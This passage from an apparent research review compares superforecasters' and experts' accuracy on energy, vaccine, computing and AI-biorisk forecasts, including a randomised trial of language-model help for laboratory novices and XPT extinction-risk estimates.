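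The Wave 8 question on general AI avoids this confusion because it is about the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree that such a system exists, an event that either happens or does not. In Waves 9 and 10, however, the Forecasting Research Institute again used the slow and rapid scenarios, this time as conditions for other forecasts. The median expert put annual deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria in 2050 at 1.65 million if AI progress is slow and 500,000 if it is rapid. The difference was smaller among superforecasters. They may expect AI to do less for health, or they may have pictured the two scenarios differently.

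## Forecasts of energy, vaccine and computing milestones

In 2022 superforecasters expected too little progress from AI but too much from climate technology. A general habit of assuming technologies change slowly would explain only the first error. Forecasts about energy, vaccines and computer hardware help show which way people err outside AI, although few of these forecasts have published scores and many came from people who were not superforecasters.

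### Hydrogen and carbon capture

Two of the XPT's resolved questions concerned technologies that barely existed at commercial scale in 2022. One asked what it would cost to make a kilogram of hydrogen with renewable electricity. This means splitting water, which releases no carbon dioxide, whereas most hydrogen comes from fossil fuels. The other asked how much carbon dioxide machines would capture directly from the air in a year. The Forecasting Research Institute gives these medians and outcomes:

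| Question for 2024 | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of renewable hydrogen, per kg | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| CO₂ captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Superforecasters and experts were both too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture, and the experts were more so. The superforecasters' median forecast for hydrogen was $3 too low, and the experts' was $4 too low. For carbon capture, the superforecasters' median was too high by a factor of 32, and the experts' by a factor of 60.

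The superforecasters were more accurate than the experts on carbon capture, but the size of their advantage depends on the scale. In tonnes, their error was about half the experts'. On a logarithmic scale, which treats every tenfold difference as an equal step and suits a quantity that could be tiny or very large, their error was 85% of the experts'. The logarithmic comparison seems fairer, because a forecast 32 times too high is little more useful to a planner than one 60 times too high.

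Plants were already capturing about 10,000 tonnes a year in 2022, so a forecast of no change would have been almost exactly right. Participants may have counted on plants that companies had announced but not built. One plant planned for Texas was designed to capture up to 500,000 tonnes a year but did not open in 2024.

When so much depends on one project, medians can exaggerate the disagreement between forecasters. Someone who gives the plant a 45% chance of running on time has a median close to zero, while someone who gives it 55% has a median of several hundred thousand tonnes. They nearly agree, but one will look far more accurate. FRI's medians show that participants were too optimistic, but the size of the error is a less reliable measure of how wrong they were than it seems.

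Professional energy analysts were also too optimistic about hydrogen. Argus Media's *IEA raises 2030 renewable H2 cost estimates* (2024) reports that the International Energy Agency (IEA) raised its estimates of future costs in October 2024. Companies had announced plants that could make more than 22 million tonnes a year by 2030. Even in the IEA's most favourable scenario, less than 1 million tonnes of that output would cost under $2 a kilogram, all of it in China.

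The superforecasters' lead on these two questions is weak evidence of better judgement. Both forecasts could have failed for the same reason, such as the rise in interest rates after 2022, which made plants with high upfront costs more expensive to finance. Superforecasters would also have come out ahead if they expected less change than experts from every technology. That tendency would also explain why they did worse than experts on AI (see the later section on status-quo anchoring).

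### Solar power, batteries and cost models

Forecasts of solar power and batteries, by contrast, have usually been too pessimistic. The costs of solar panels, wind turbines and batteries fell by roughly 10% a year for several decades, and many analysts kept expecting the fall to slow. *Clean technology cost projections*, a data paper for energy system modelers, cites studies that found this pessimism in many published projections, especially for solar panels and batteries.

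*The Cleantech Revolution* (2024), a set of slides that argues for a rapid energy transition, compares successive editions of the IEA's World Energy Outlook and concludes that even neutral analysts projected linear growth when it was exponential. The difference is small at first but grows quickly. A country that installs 100 gigawatts of solar panels this year and 125 next year would install 300 eight years from now if installations kept rising by 25 gigawatts a year, but almost 600 if they kept rising by 25% a year.

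The IEA's record is an imperfect guide to forecasting skill because its outlooks are scenarios, which estimate what would follow from given policies. Governments may adopt stronger policies later, so a figure that turns out too low can still have been correct for the policies assumed. But many planners used these figures as forecasts, which would have led them to expect too little solar power.

For technologies with a long production record, analysts can use an experience curve instead of asking people. The curve relates cost to the total number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

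Cost now = starting cost × (units made by now / units made at the start)^(−b)

The number b comes from past data and determines how much the cost falls each time total production doubles. If the cost falls 20% per doubling, a panel that costs $100 today will cost $80 after one doubling and $64 after two. The forecaster then only has to estimate how quickly production will grow.

In a 2021 study, Meng and colleagues compared projections from experience curves with expert elicitation, which means asking specialists for their own estimates. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* reports that the projections forecast the costs of energy technologies better than the specialists did. It adds that specialists do poorly when asked for future costs directly, especially for new technologies. This agrees with the XPT, where individual participants failed to beat trend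 extrapolation.

But an experience curve requires a history of production, and renewable hydrogen and direct air capture had little in 2022. The method was therefore hardest to apply to the two technologies on which the XPT participants' forecasts were furthest off.

For such cases, according to the geothermal paper, Sievert and colleagues (2024) asked specialists to rate how complex a technology's design is and how much builders have to adapt it to each site. They then looked up how fast costs had fallen for other technologies with similar ratings. A standard, factory-made product such as a solar panel tends to get cheaper faster than a large plant that engineers design afresh for each location.

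The researchers tested the method on onshore wind, solar panels and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to produce heat. Their projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but the test covered only three technologies whose outcomes were already known, and a wide range can overlap with actual costs without being very informative. If the method also works for new technologies, specialists can contribute more by describing a technology than by guessing its cost. Forecasters can then estimate the cost from the past costs of similar technologies, much as superforecasters use base rates.

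### COVID-19 vaccines

Superforecasters' predictions about vaccines in 2020 were a public test of their skill on a medical technology. Open Philanthropy commissioned forecasts about the pandemic from Good Judgment's forecasters, who were superforecasters in the strict sense.

Bloomberg Businessweek's *‘Superforecasters’ Say a Covid-19 Vaccine Is Still a Ways Off* (2020) reported on 27 May that superforecasters saw a 9% chance of a vaccine being widely available before April 2021. Regulators in Britain and the United States authorised the first vaccine in December 2020. By the end of March 2021, more than 90 million people in the United States had received at least one dose.

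If that counts as widely available, the forecast's Brier penalty is (1 − 0.09)², or 0.83, much worse than the 0.25 for saying 50%. A stricter definition is that any adult could book a vaccination. The United States reached that point about three weeks after the deadline, so under this definition the penalty is only 0.008. Most people would probably say that the vaccine came much sooner than the superforecasters expected, but the score on a question about adoption can depend heavily on its wording.

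The 9% forecast may have been reasonable even though the event happened. In May 2020, no Covid-19 vaccine had entered the final stage of testing, and the fastest earlier vaccine had taken about four years to develop. We can't tell from one event whether the superforecasters were poorly calibrated or something unlikely happened. The forecast also dates from early in the pandemic, so it doesn't show how quickly they revised it as trials progressed. Revising forecasts quickly was the habit that helped them most in the original tournaments.

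Other forecasters were also too pessimistic. In *When will a vaccine targeted at the 2019 novel coronavirus (Covid-19)*, Metaculus asked when 10 million people would have received a vaccine. A community forecast built from 138 entries had a median of 8 September 2021 and a 25th percentile of 6 March 2021. The question resolved on 30 January 2021, seven months before the median and more than a month before the 25th percentile.

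Forecasts that drew on specialist knowledge had the same bias. The Center for Global Development's *COVID-19 Vaccine Predictions* fed estimates from expert interviews into a model of vaccine development and manufacturing. The model gave a 50% chance that a vaccine would be good enough for a strict regulator to approve by the end of April 2021, and an 85% chance by the end of that year. Approval came about four months before the 50% date, a fairly small error.

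The forecast for manufacturing was much further off. The modellers expected that making enough vaccine for the world's 50 million medical staff would probably take more than a year after approval. By early February 2021, two months after the first approvals, health services worldwide had given about 100 million doses, enough to give 50 million people two each. The modellers warned that more optimistic or pessimistic inputs gave very different results, so the error may lie in the experts' inputs rather than the model.

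The Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness's *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020) summarises a survey of 28 vaccine specialists with a median of 25 years' experience. Their median forecast, published in late September, was a 40% chance that the first field study would fail to show that a vaccine worked. Six weeks later, Pfizer and BioNTech announced that their vaccine was more than 90% effective. The specialists' implied 60% chance of success was cautious but on the right side of 50%.

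Some forecasters did expect a fast result. One wrote in UnHerd about predicting in August 2020 that the United States would most likely have enough doses for 25 million people around February 2021, which was very close. Another, Jonathon Kitson, predicted in October that Britain would approve a vaccine in December and begin using it in January. Britain did both in December. These successes show that an accurate forecast was possible with the information available by late summer. We can't infer from them how common such forecasts were, because people whose predictions failed had less reason to write about them.

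The superforecasters made their forecast in May, while the specialists and the UnHerd author made theirs after large trials had begun. They also answered different questions. We therefore can't tell from the vaccine record whether superforecasters or specialists were more accurate, but nearly all of these forecasts were too cautious.

### The price of computing

XPT forecasters predicted the lowest retail price, at the end of 2024, of enough processing power to do a billion calculations a second. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar converted their answers into calculations per dollar. The superforecasters' median was 7 × 10¹⁷. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate of the value at the time was already above the upper end of the superforecasters' 90% range, which was roughly twice their median.

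Part of this error came from carelessness. Hadshar reports that some participants had used old price data and so unknowingly predicted that computing would cost more in future than it already did. Checking the current price would have corrected this without any special insight into how computing would develop. An expert could have made the same mistake, but people who buy processors for their work would be more likely to notice it.

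Hadshar also compares the superforecasters with Ajeya Cotra, who forecast computing prices at Open Philanthropy for a model of when AI might transform the economy. In 2022 Cotra expected a dollar to buy 3.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations in 2025, more than five times the superforecasters' figure for 2024. Much of the gap arises because Cotra assumed that large companies pay a half to a third of the usual price, while the XPT asked about retail prices. Her forecast was still closer than theirs to Epoch AI's estimate, although it too had proved inaccurate by 2023.

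Cotra also expected the price of computing to fall faster, halving every 2.5 years, while the superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2050 imply a halving every 4.1 years. Over those 26 years, Cotra's rate would make computing about 1,350 times cheaper and the superforecasters' rate would make it about 80 times cheaper, a difference nobody can score until 2050. Cotra included gains specific to machine learning, which the XPT question left out, and she called this her least reliable forecast.

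The XPT's superforecasters also underestimated spending. They expected the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024 to use $35 million of computing, according to Hadshar, compared with $60 million for experts from all the tournament's fields. Epoch AI's estimate for 2023 was already $60 million. Cotra, who had studied the subject closely, overestimated spending. In 2020 she assumed $1 billion for 2025, far above Epoch AI's 2023 figure, and in 2022 she lowered the odds of such a large run.

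Participants also forecast how much more efficiently computers would learn to classify images than in 2012. The latest figure they had, from May 2019, was a 44-fold improvement in about seven years, or a doubling roughly every 16 months. One team calculated that the same pace would give a 382-fold improvement by 2024. Another team argued that such growth is very hard to sustain and usually falls back towards the average.

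The superforecasters' medians for 2024 and 2030 imply a doubling about every 19 months, only a little slower than the old trend. Epoch AI later estimated from historical data that the doubling time was closer to nine months. The superforecasters did consider the trend, but the figures they started from seem to have understated progress. Several teams also noted that the public table of results had few entries and hardly anyone updated it, so it might miss further progress.

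### Supercomputers and rocket launches

Forecasters other than superforecasters have answered most of the larger sets of technology questions. SciCast, a science and technology project that ran from 2013 to 2015, took forecasts from the public. In 2022 Metaculus asked its users questions about 30 data series from the website Our World in Data. Its Pro Forecasters also took part, according to Metaculus's *Forecasting Our World in Data*. They come from the most accurate 2% of Metaculus users, the same share that the Good Judgment Project selected as superforecasters, but they qualified on Metaculus's own mix of questions.

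Forecasters predicted each series 1, 3, 10, 30 and 100 years ahead. Metaculus offered $20,000 in prizes for accuracy on the one- and three-year questions and for good analysis on the longer ones. It published the forecasts on 1 February 2023, and the dates for the 2023 and 2025 predictions have now passed.

A forum user has since asked two language models to compare those predictions with the outcomes. The two comparisons differed on some results, including the supercomputer question, and one was based on the text of Metaculus's report without the exact medians. The figures below come from the comparison that used the report's tables, and they are provisional until someone checks them by hand.

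According to this account, the professionals expected the world's fastest supercomputer to reach 4.1 exaFLOPS (4.1 billion billion calculations a second) in 2025. El Capitan, which led the standard ranking that November, reached 1.8. Their median forecast for the largest amount of computing used to train an AI model was about 3 × 10²⁵ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 17 times as much.

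The professionals therefore expected too much growth on one measure of computing and far too little on another. The supercomputer ranking consists mostly of scientific machines and includes only those whose owners submit a test result, while AI companies were spending heavily on their own hardware. A forecaster who correctly expected the world to build much more computing power could still have missed both figures, because they depended on who built it and what each measure counted.

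Forecasts of space launches were much better. The professionals expected 4,300 objects to go into space in 2025, and the count was 4,510. SpaceX was already launching satellites at a high rate when the tournament began, so the question tested how well forecasters could extend a visible trend rather than whether they could foresee a new kind of rocket.

The professionals were closer than Metaculus's wider community on supercomputers and space launches, but further off on AI training. Three questions are too few to show whether a record of accurate forecasting helped. Some of the other forecasts may be impossible to score clearly. For instance, the official US series on the cost of sequencing a human genome appears to have stopped in 2022, so the figure needed to check those forecasts may never be published.

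### The direction of error by type of technology

Prieto found that forecasts in an earlier Metaculus tournament were too low on AI benchmarks and too high on most other measures. In the version of the review on Open Philanthropy's website, Prieto thought this could mean that AI improves quickly on well-defined tests while attention and practical effects lag behind, though the review also lists problems with that reading.

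If the pattern held for other technologies, forecasts would be too low for measured performance and too high for adoption and cost targets. Hydrogen and carbon capture fit this pattern, but there are too many exceptions for it to be useful. Countries adopted solar power faster than analysts projected, vaccines reached the public sooner than most forecasters expected, and computing became cheaper than the XPT's superforecasters predicted. Supercomputer performance rose more slowly than Metaculus's professionals predicted.

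Whether a technology had already been growing rapidly seems to be a better guide. Solar panels, batteries and computing had been getting cheaper for decades, and forecasters underestimated how long that would continue. Direct air capture had no such record, and its forecasts depended on plants that did not yet exist. Large plants often open late, whereas manufacturers can keep producing more of something they already know how to make. Vaccines fit this pattern less well because there was no trend to extend, but governments paid for factories before the trials had finished, which removed much of the usual delay.

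This second pattern is itself a guess made after the outcomes were known. The XPT can test it once the 2030 answers are in, when the Forecasting Research Institute will score forecasts of hydrogen costs, carbon capture and the share of electricity from solar and wind. If the pattern holds, participants will again have been too optimistic about hydrogen and carbon capture but will have underestimated solar and wind. A group that simply expects less change than the other should then be more accurate on hydrogen and carbon capture but less accurate on solar and wind. If superforecasters are more accurate on all three, that would be much better evidence that their skill carries over to technology.

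## Forecasts of AI-enabled biological risk

Researchers worry that language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could help non-specialists cause an epidemic. To forecast that risk, forecasters have to judge how soon AI will have a given ability and how much that ability would raise the danger. Researchers have already checked one forecast about timing, and a laboratory trial has produced some early evidence about the danger.

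### The 2025 survey

The XPT gave little insight into how forecasters think about such risks. According to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, FRI kept questions about catastrophic pathogens out of the main tournament because written explanations might spread dangerous ideas. Participants answered these questions in surveys before and after the tournament, without giving reasons.

FRI returned to the subject with a survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, conducted between December 2024 and February 2025 and published in July 2025. The experts included university biologists and researchers at biosecurity think tanks, and 59% of them reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology.

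The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert gave this a 0.3% chance of happening in 2028. FRI then described 13 things that AI might be able to do by early 2026 and asked how each would change that figure. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. Several other abilities led to similar increases. FRI's summary describes the superforecasters' results as similar but gives no separate figures for them.

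Experts also thought that safeguards could remove most of the added risk. Their median estimate of the risk was 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders.

### The virology test

The troubleshooting test is the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio helped to develop. Its questions cover how to solve problems that arise in laboratory work. Most participants expected that AI would not match the best of five teams of virologists on the test until after 2030. In April 2025, months after the survey, FRI and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the best team.

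The typical forecast was therefore more than five years too late. FRI reports the same error for experts and superforecasters but does not say which group came closer. It also thinks AI has probably reached a second ability on its list, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats. Most experts had expected AI to reach the abilities on the list between 2030 and 2040.

This resembles the underestimates of AI benchmarks in the XPT, except that XPT participants could look up current scores on the benchmarks they were forecasting. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the researchers compared AI with the virologists only after collecting the forecasts, so participants had to guess the virologists' score as well as the speed of AI progress. Someone who overestimated the virologists would have given too late a date even with an accurate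 view of AI.

An AI system can reach "expert level" on tests like this and still get most of the answers wrong, because experts' own scores can be low. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives an average human score of 40% on a set of SecureBio's virology questions. On SecureBio's newer test about human pathogens, a score of 31% beats the median expert biologist, even though each expert answered questions chosen for their own field, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

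The result also depends on the test. In mid-2025, a model could match a team of virologists on one troubleshooting test. But the same OpenAI document reports that all the models it covered, including o3, scored below the median of 19 scientists with doctorates on a different set of questions about faulty laboratory procedures.

### From an ability to a risk

An overall risk estimate combines a forecast of timing with two estimates of danger:

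Risk = P(AI has the ability) × risk if it does + P(AI lacks it) × risk if it doesn't

Suppose a forecaster in January 2025 gives AI a 5% chance of passing the virology test by early 2026, and puts the risk of an epidemic in 2028 at 1.5% if AI passes and 0.24% if it does not. The forecaster's overall estimate of the risk is then 0.05 × 1.5% + 0.95 × 0.24%, or about 0.3%. If AI passes and the forecaster's other beliefs stay the same, the estimate should rise to 1.5%.

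But the forecaster's other beliefs may change. The forecaster may have expected the test to be out of reach for years because passing it seemed to require broad laboratory competence. If a model with obvious weaknesses passes, the forecaster has reason to think the test requires less than it seemed to. In that case, 0.24% was a poor estimate of the risk without the ability, or 1.5% was a poor estimate of the risk with it, and we can't tell which from the early pass alone.

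The 1.5% figure may also be right, or too low. It is a forecast for 2028, and an AI passing the test early suggests that AI will be more capable by then than expected. A forecaster could raise the estimate for that reason while thinking that answering test questions adds little danger in itself. Evidence that the models of 2025 gave novices little help would not refute that forecast.

The experts seem to have found this step difficult. Their median forecast of the risk was 1.5% if AI matched virologists on a test, but 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. The second condition seems much more dangerous, because it assumes that people can do the work, not just that a model can answer questions about it. The difference between the medians may be noise, but one would expect the second to be much higher.

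*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* proposes a more explicit way to turn test results into estimates of risk, using historical cases, expert judgement and base rates. In its hypothetical example, AI raises the share of science undergraduates able to make a complex pathogen by ten percentage points and also has a significant effect in a study of operational risk. This method seems better than relying on one test, because an attacker would need more than laboratory skill, but it still relies on expert judgement for quantities that nobody has measured.

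Waiting until the end of 2028 will hardly help determine whether the annual risk is 0.3% or 1.5%, because a year without such an epidemic is almost equally likely either way (99.7% or 98.5%). Evidence about the danger has to come from earlier steps, such as whether AI helps novices do laboratory work.

### A trial with novices

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked without help from staff for up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that model part of the work of producing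 a virus. The researchers who assessed the results did not know which group each participant was in.

The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks. Five of the 76 people in the internet group did (6.6%), compared with four of the 77 in the AI group (5.2%). The models included o3, which had matched the virologists a few months earlier, and they ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Access to models that could answer expert questions therefore did not visibly increase novices' ability to finish the work.

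However, the trial had only nine successes in total, too few to estimate the size of any effect precisely. The 95% interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of success, their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it.

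Other results point to a modest benefit. The AI group had more successes on four of the five tasks, and a larger share of the group reached each intermediate step for 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Combining the data from all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result.

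Participants' behaviour gives some idea of why AI did not help more. Both groups rated YouTube the most useful resource. Models often gave wrong answers on the task that required the most technical detail, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the researchers could test this. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to rate the models as less helpful, while the internet group increasingly believed AI would have helped them.

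The trial is limited as a guide to the future mainly because of the age of its models. It ran from June to August 2025, and GPT-5 became available to participants only in the final weeks. Later models may make fewer errors, and people may get better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. The trial was also easier than real life in some ways, since the researchers supplied the materials and equipment and simplified some of the work. It is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers in eight weeks, but much weaker evidence about whether models could do so in 2028.

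### Who predicted the trial best

FRI asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they were known. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, reports these median forecasts for the share of novices who would complete all three core tasks. The last column divides the AI figure by the internet figure.

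| Forecasters | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Both groups of experts combined | 20% | 40% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

Superforecasters' forecasts were the closest for both success rates. Their forecast for the AI group was still three times too high, while the virologists' was almost eight times too high. The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists.

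The superforecasters' advantage came from judging how hard the work would be for novices, not how much AI would help. Both they and the experts as a group expected AI to double the success rate. The virologists expected a smaller proportional increase, which was closer to the trial's result and to the later estimate of 1.4 times for a typical task. The expected increases are ratios of medians, which only roughly summarize what individuals believed, and the trial could not rule out a doubling. Still, it matters that superforecasters showed no advantage in predicting AI's effect, because the purpose was to learn whether AI adds to the danger.

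Surprisingly, virologists, who know the work best, overestimated beginners the most. They may have forgotten how much they had to learn, or pictured the students they usually meet, who have teachers to help them. The researchers who ran the trial also overestimated beginners, planning for success rates of 18.8% and 40.4% after consulting experts and running a pilot.

With such small groups, chance could account for some of the differences. On the AI group's success rate, the gap between superforecasters and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Parry and colleagues also drew repeated random samples from their respondents. They call the order of the three groups robust, but it stayed the same in just over 75% of the samples.

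The ranking of individuals provides stronger evidence. Across 12 questions about the trial, 10 of the 15 most accurate respondents were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. If group made no difference, about six of the 15 would be superforecasters, and the chance of 10 or more would be around 2%. Superforecasters therefore probably did forecast this trial better. But it was only one trial, and its disappointing outcome, like those for hydrogen and carbon capture in the XPT, favoured anyone who expected little change.

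### Risk estimates after the trial

The 77 forecasters also estimated the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, including one from an accidental release, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion in damage. Their median before seeing the trial's results was 0.3%. FRI ran this survey after o3 had matched the virologists on the test, yet the median was the same as the experts' starting figure in the earlier study and far below the 1.5% those experts had forecast if an AI did so. The respondents and the definition of the event were different, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone ignored o3's result, but it suggests that the earlier experts' view that such a result would raise the risk fivefold was not widely shared.

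The middle half of the forecasts ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range. Forecasters' accuracy on the trial explained little of this disagreement. The 15 most accurate had a median forecast of 0.18%, lower than the others' median but well within that range. A forecaster can judge novices' laboratory skills correctly and still know little about how many people want to cause an epidemic.

Three months later, 65 of the forecasters answered again after seeing the results. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%, and the forecasts moved closer together. Some of that agreement may be conformity rather than learning, because respondents had also seen one another's forecasts.

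Forecasters lowered their expectations of AI assistance much more. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed if researchers repeated the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. Both figures are close to the 2025 result and allow for little improvement in five years. The errors on the virology test are a reason to suspect that the forecasters adjusted too far.

The forecasters thought a different result would change the risk. If a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median risk estimate would be 0.7%. If half succeeded with AI, it would be 1.3%. They therefore thought a fivefold increase in laboratory success would roughly double the risk, whereas the experts in the earlier study thought a good score on a written test would multiply it by five. The newer estimates are more plausible because they are based on what people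 manage to do and allow for the other obstacles to an attack.

### Earlier predictions of attacks

Experts were forecasting biological attacks long before language models existed. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) reports that, after the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo's attacks in the 1990s, several public figures and political scientists predicted that terrorists would cause mass casualties with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons within five or ten years. It mentions surveys of informed opinion by Senator Richard Lugar and the terrorism researcher Gary Ackerman as part of the same trend. No biological attack on that scale had occurred by the time of the review.

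Ackerman later helped lead a more systematic project at START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland. START's *Anatomizing Chemical and Biological Non-State Adversaries* (2014) used expert judgement, a statistical model and a review of past cases to rank the groups most likely to threaten the United States with chemical or biological weapons over the next decade. All three methods placed al-Qaida's core group and two of its affiliates among the main threats, and the experts also highlighted disgruntled scientists acting alone.

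These rankings can't be scored like the forecasts of the novice trial, because they show only who was more likely to attack, not how likely an attack was. The absence of a major attack therefore doesn't make them wrong. START judged a large biological attack by al-Qaida's core group unlikely, and none has occurred, but almost any forecaster would have got that right. The older predictions of mass casualties are a reason to be wary of high estimates from specialists, but they don't show whether superforecasters would have done better, because nobody had yet identified any superforecasters.

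## Short-run accuracy and estimates of extinction risk

If humanity dies out, nobody will be left to score the forecasts, and forecasts that it will survive until 2100 can't be scored for more than 70 years. FRI therefore tested whether the XPT participants who were most accurate on short-run questions also gave different estimates of long-run risk. If the most accurate forecasters had settled on a low or high figure, that would have been a reason to trust it. So far, short-run accuracy and long-run risk estimates seem unrelated, although the test was too weak to rule out a moderate link.

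### The estimates for 2100

The tournament asked about two kinds of disaster. In a catastrophe, more than 10% of humans die within five years. Extinction includes any fall in the population to below 5,000. Hadshar reports these median estimates of the chance that AI causes each one, from 88 superforecasters and about 30 AI experts:

| Disaster caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
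| Catastrophe | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

For extinction caused by AI by 2100, the experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. The medians for extinction from any cause are 6% for experts and 1% for superforecasters, though people sometimes quote these as estimates for AI. For a catastrophe from any cause, the Forecasting Research Institute puts the medians at 20% for experts and 9% for superforecasters. The experts' totals include experts from all the tournament's fields, so they aren't strictly comparable with the AI experts' figures.

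Superforecasters gave nuclear weapons a 4% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100, almost twice the chance they gave AI. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

Individual estimates also varied enormously, which the medians do not show. According to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, an analysis of the tournament's data, 163 participants estimated the risk of extinction from AI. Among those who gave an answer above zero, the lowest 5% put the risk by 2100 at about one in a million or less, and one in a million is roughly 1/4,000 of the superforecasters' median.

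In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because only some participants answered the survey.) Under the same assumption, the medians for extinction by 2200 were 3% for superforecasters and 7% for experts. The groups still disagreed when they assumed the same technology, but the gap was smaller for 2200 than for 2100.

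Whether one uses the experts' or the superforecasters' numbers can decide a policy question. In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2024) weighed the benefits of faster science against the danger that it would help people engineer deadly viruses. From the tournament's forecasts, he estimated that the experts' annual risk of extinction was 140 times the superforecasters'. In one version of his model, someone who accepts the experts' figures and values humanity's future at more than 100 years of present welfare should not want science to speed up. With the superforecasters' figures, the future would have to be worth vastly more for the same conclusion to hold. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters. The two groups were closer when FRI asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, and both gave AI the largest share.

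### Accuracy and risk in the tournament

Anyone who prefers the superforecasters' estimates has to assume that their record is some evidence of their accuracy on questions like these. In *The Extinction Tournament*, Scott Alexander grants that the tournament mostly had no way to reward accuracy about extinction, but argues that at some point one has to trust reasonable people with good records to be smart and honest. Honesty is the smaller worry, since an honest forecaster can still be badly wrong about an event unlike any in their record.

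Once 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved, FRI tested whether participants' accuracy on them was related to their risk estimates. It ranked participants by accuracy, divided them into four equal groups, and compared the groups' median estimates of each risk by 2100. It also calculated the correlation between accuracy and each estimate. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and zero means there is no linear relationship.

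The Forecasting Research Institute reported that all the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant. It concluded that short-run accuracy so far provides limited evidence about whose long-run estimates are more credible.

Sarma and colleagues recommend tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, so that forecasters who do well can be given more weight. They acknowledge that extending the method to distant questions is an open problem. The XPT results are a setback for this proposal, because accurate and inaccurate participants gave similar estimates of extinction risk. Giving more weight to the accurate participants would have changed the group's estimate very little.

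Other forecasters with good records have also reached different conclusions about AI. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* noted that the tournament's superforecasters differed greatly from the forecasting group Samotsvety. The reader guessed that Samotsvety's members had spent longer on the subject and had deeper technical knowledge. The two groups answered differently worded questions, so the size of their disagreement is uncertain.

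### What a correlation near zero can exclude

A result that is not significant may mean that there is no relationship or that the study was too small to find one. For a correlation near zero, the 95% interval extends on either side by about:

1.96 / √(n − 3)

Here n is the number of people. With all 169 participants, this gives 0.15, and using only the 163 who gave an estimate for extinction from AI gives the same rounded figure. It would be 0.21 among the 88 superforecasters alone and about 0.38 among 29 AI experts. The tournament therefore provides some evidence about its participants as a whole, but very little about whether the more accurate AI experts were more or less worried than their colleagues.

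A correlation of 0.15 is small. If accuracy and risk estimates were normally distributed with a correlation of −0.15, the more accurate of two randomly chosen participants would give the lower risk estimate about 55% of the time. So the data rule out a strong relationship between participants' accuracy on these questions and their estimates of extinction risk.

They do not exclude a stronger relationship between that view and forecasting skill itself, because the score measures skill imperfectly. Luck plays a large part in a few dozen questions. The reliability of a score is the correlation we would expect between it and a second score for the same people on an equivalent set of questions. Unreliable measurements pull a correlation towards zero:

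Observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of accuracy score × reliability of risk estimate)

If the accuracy score had a reliability of 0.3 and the risk estimate a reliability of 0.8, the square root of their product would be 0.49, and a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as about 0.15. With 163 people, such a correlation would have slightly less than a 50% chance of being statistically significant.

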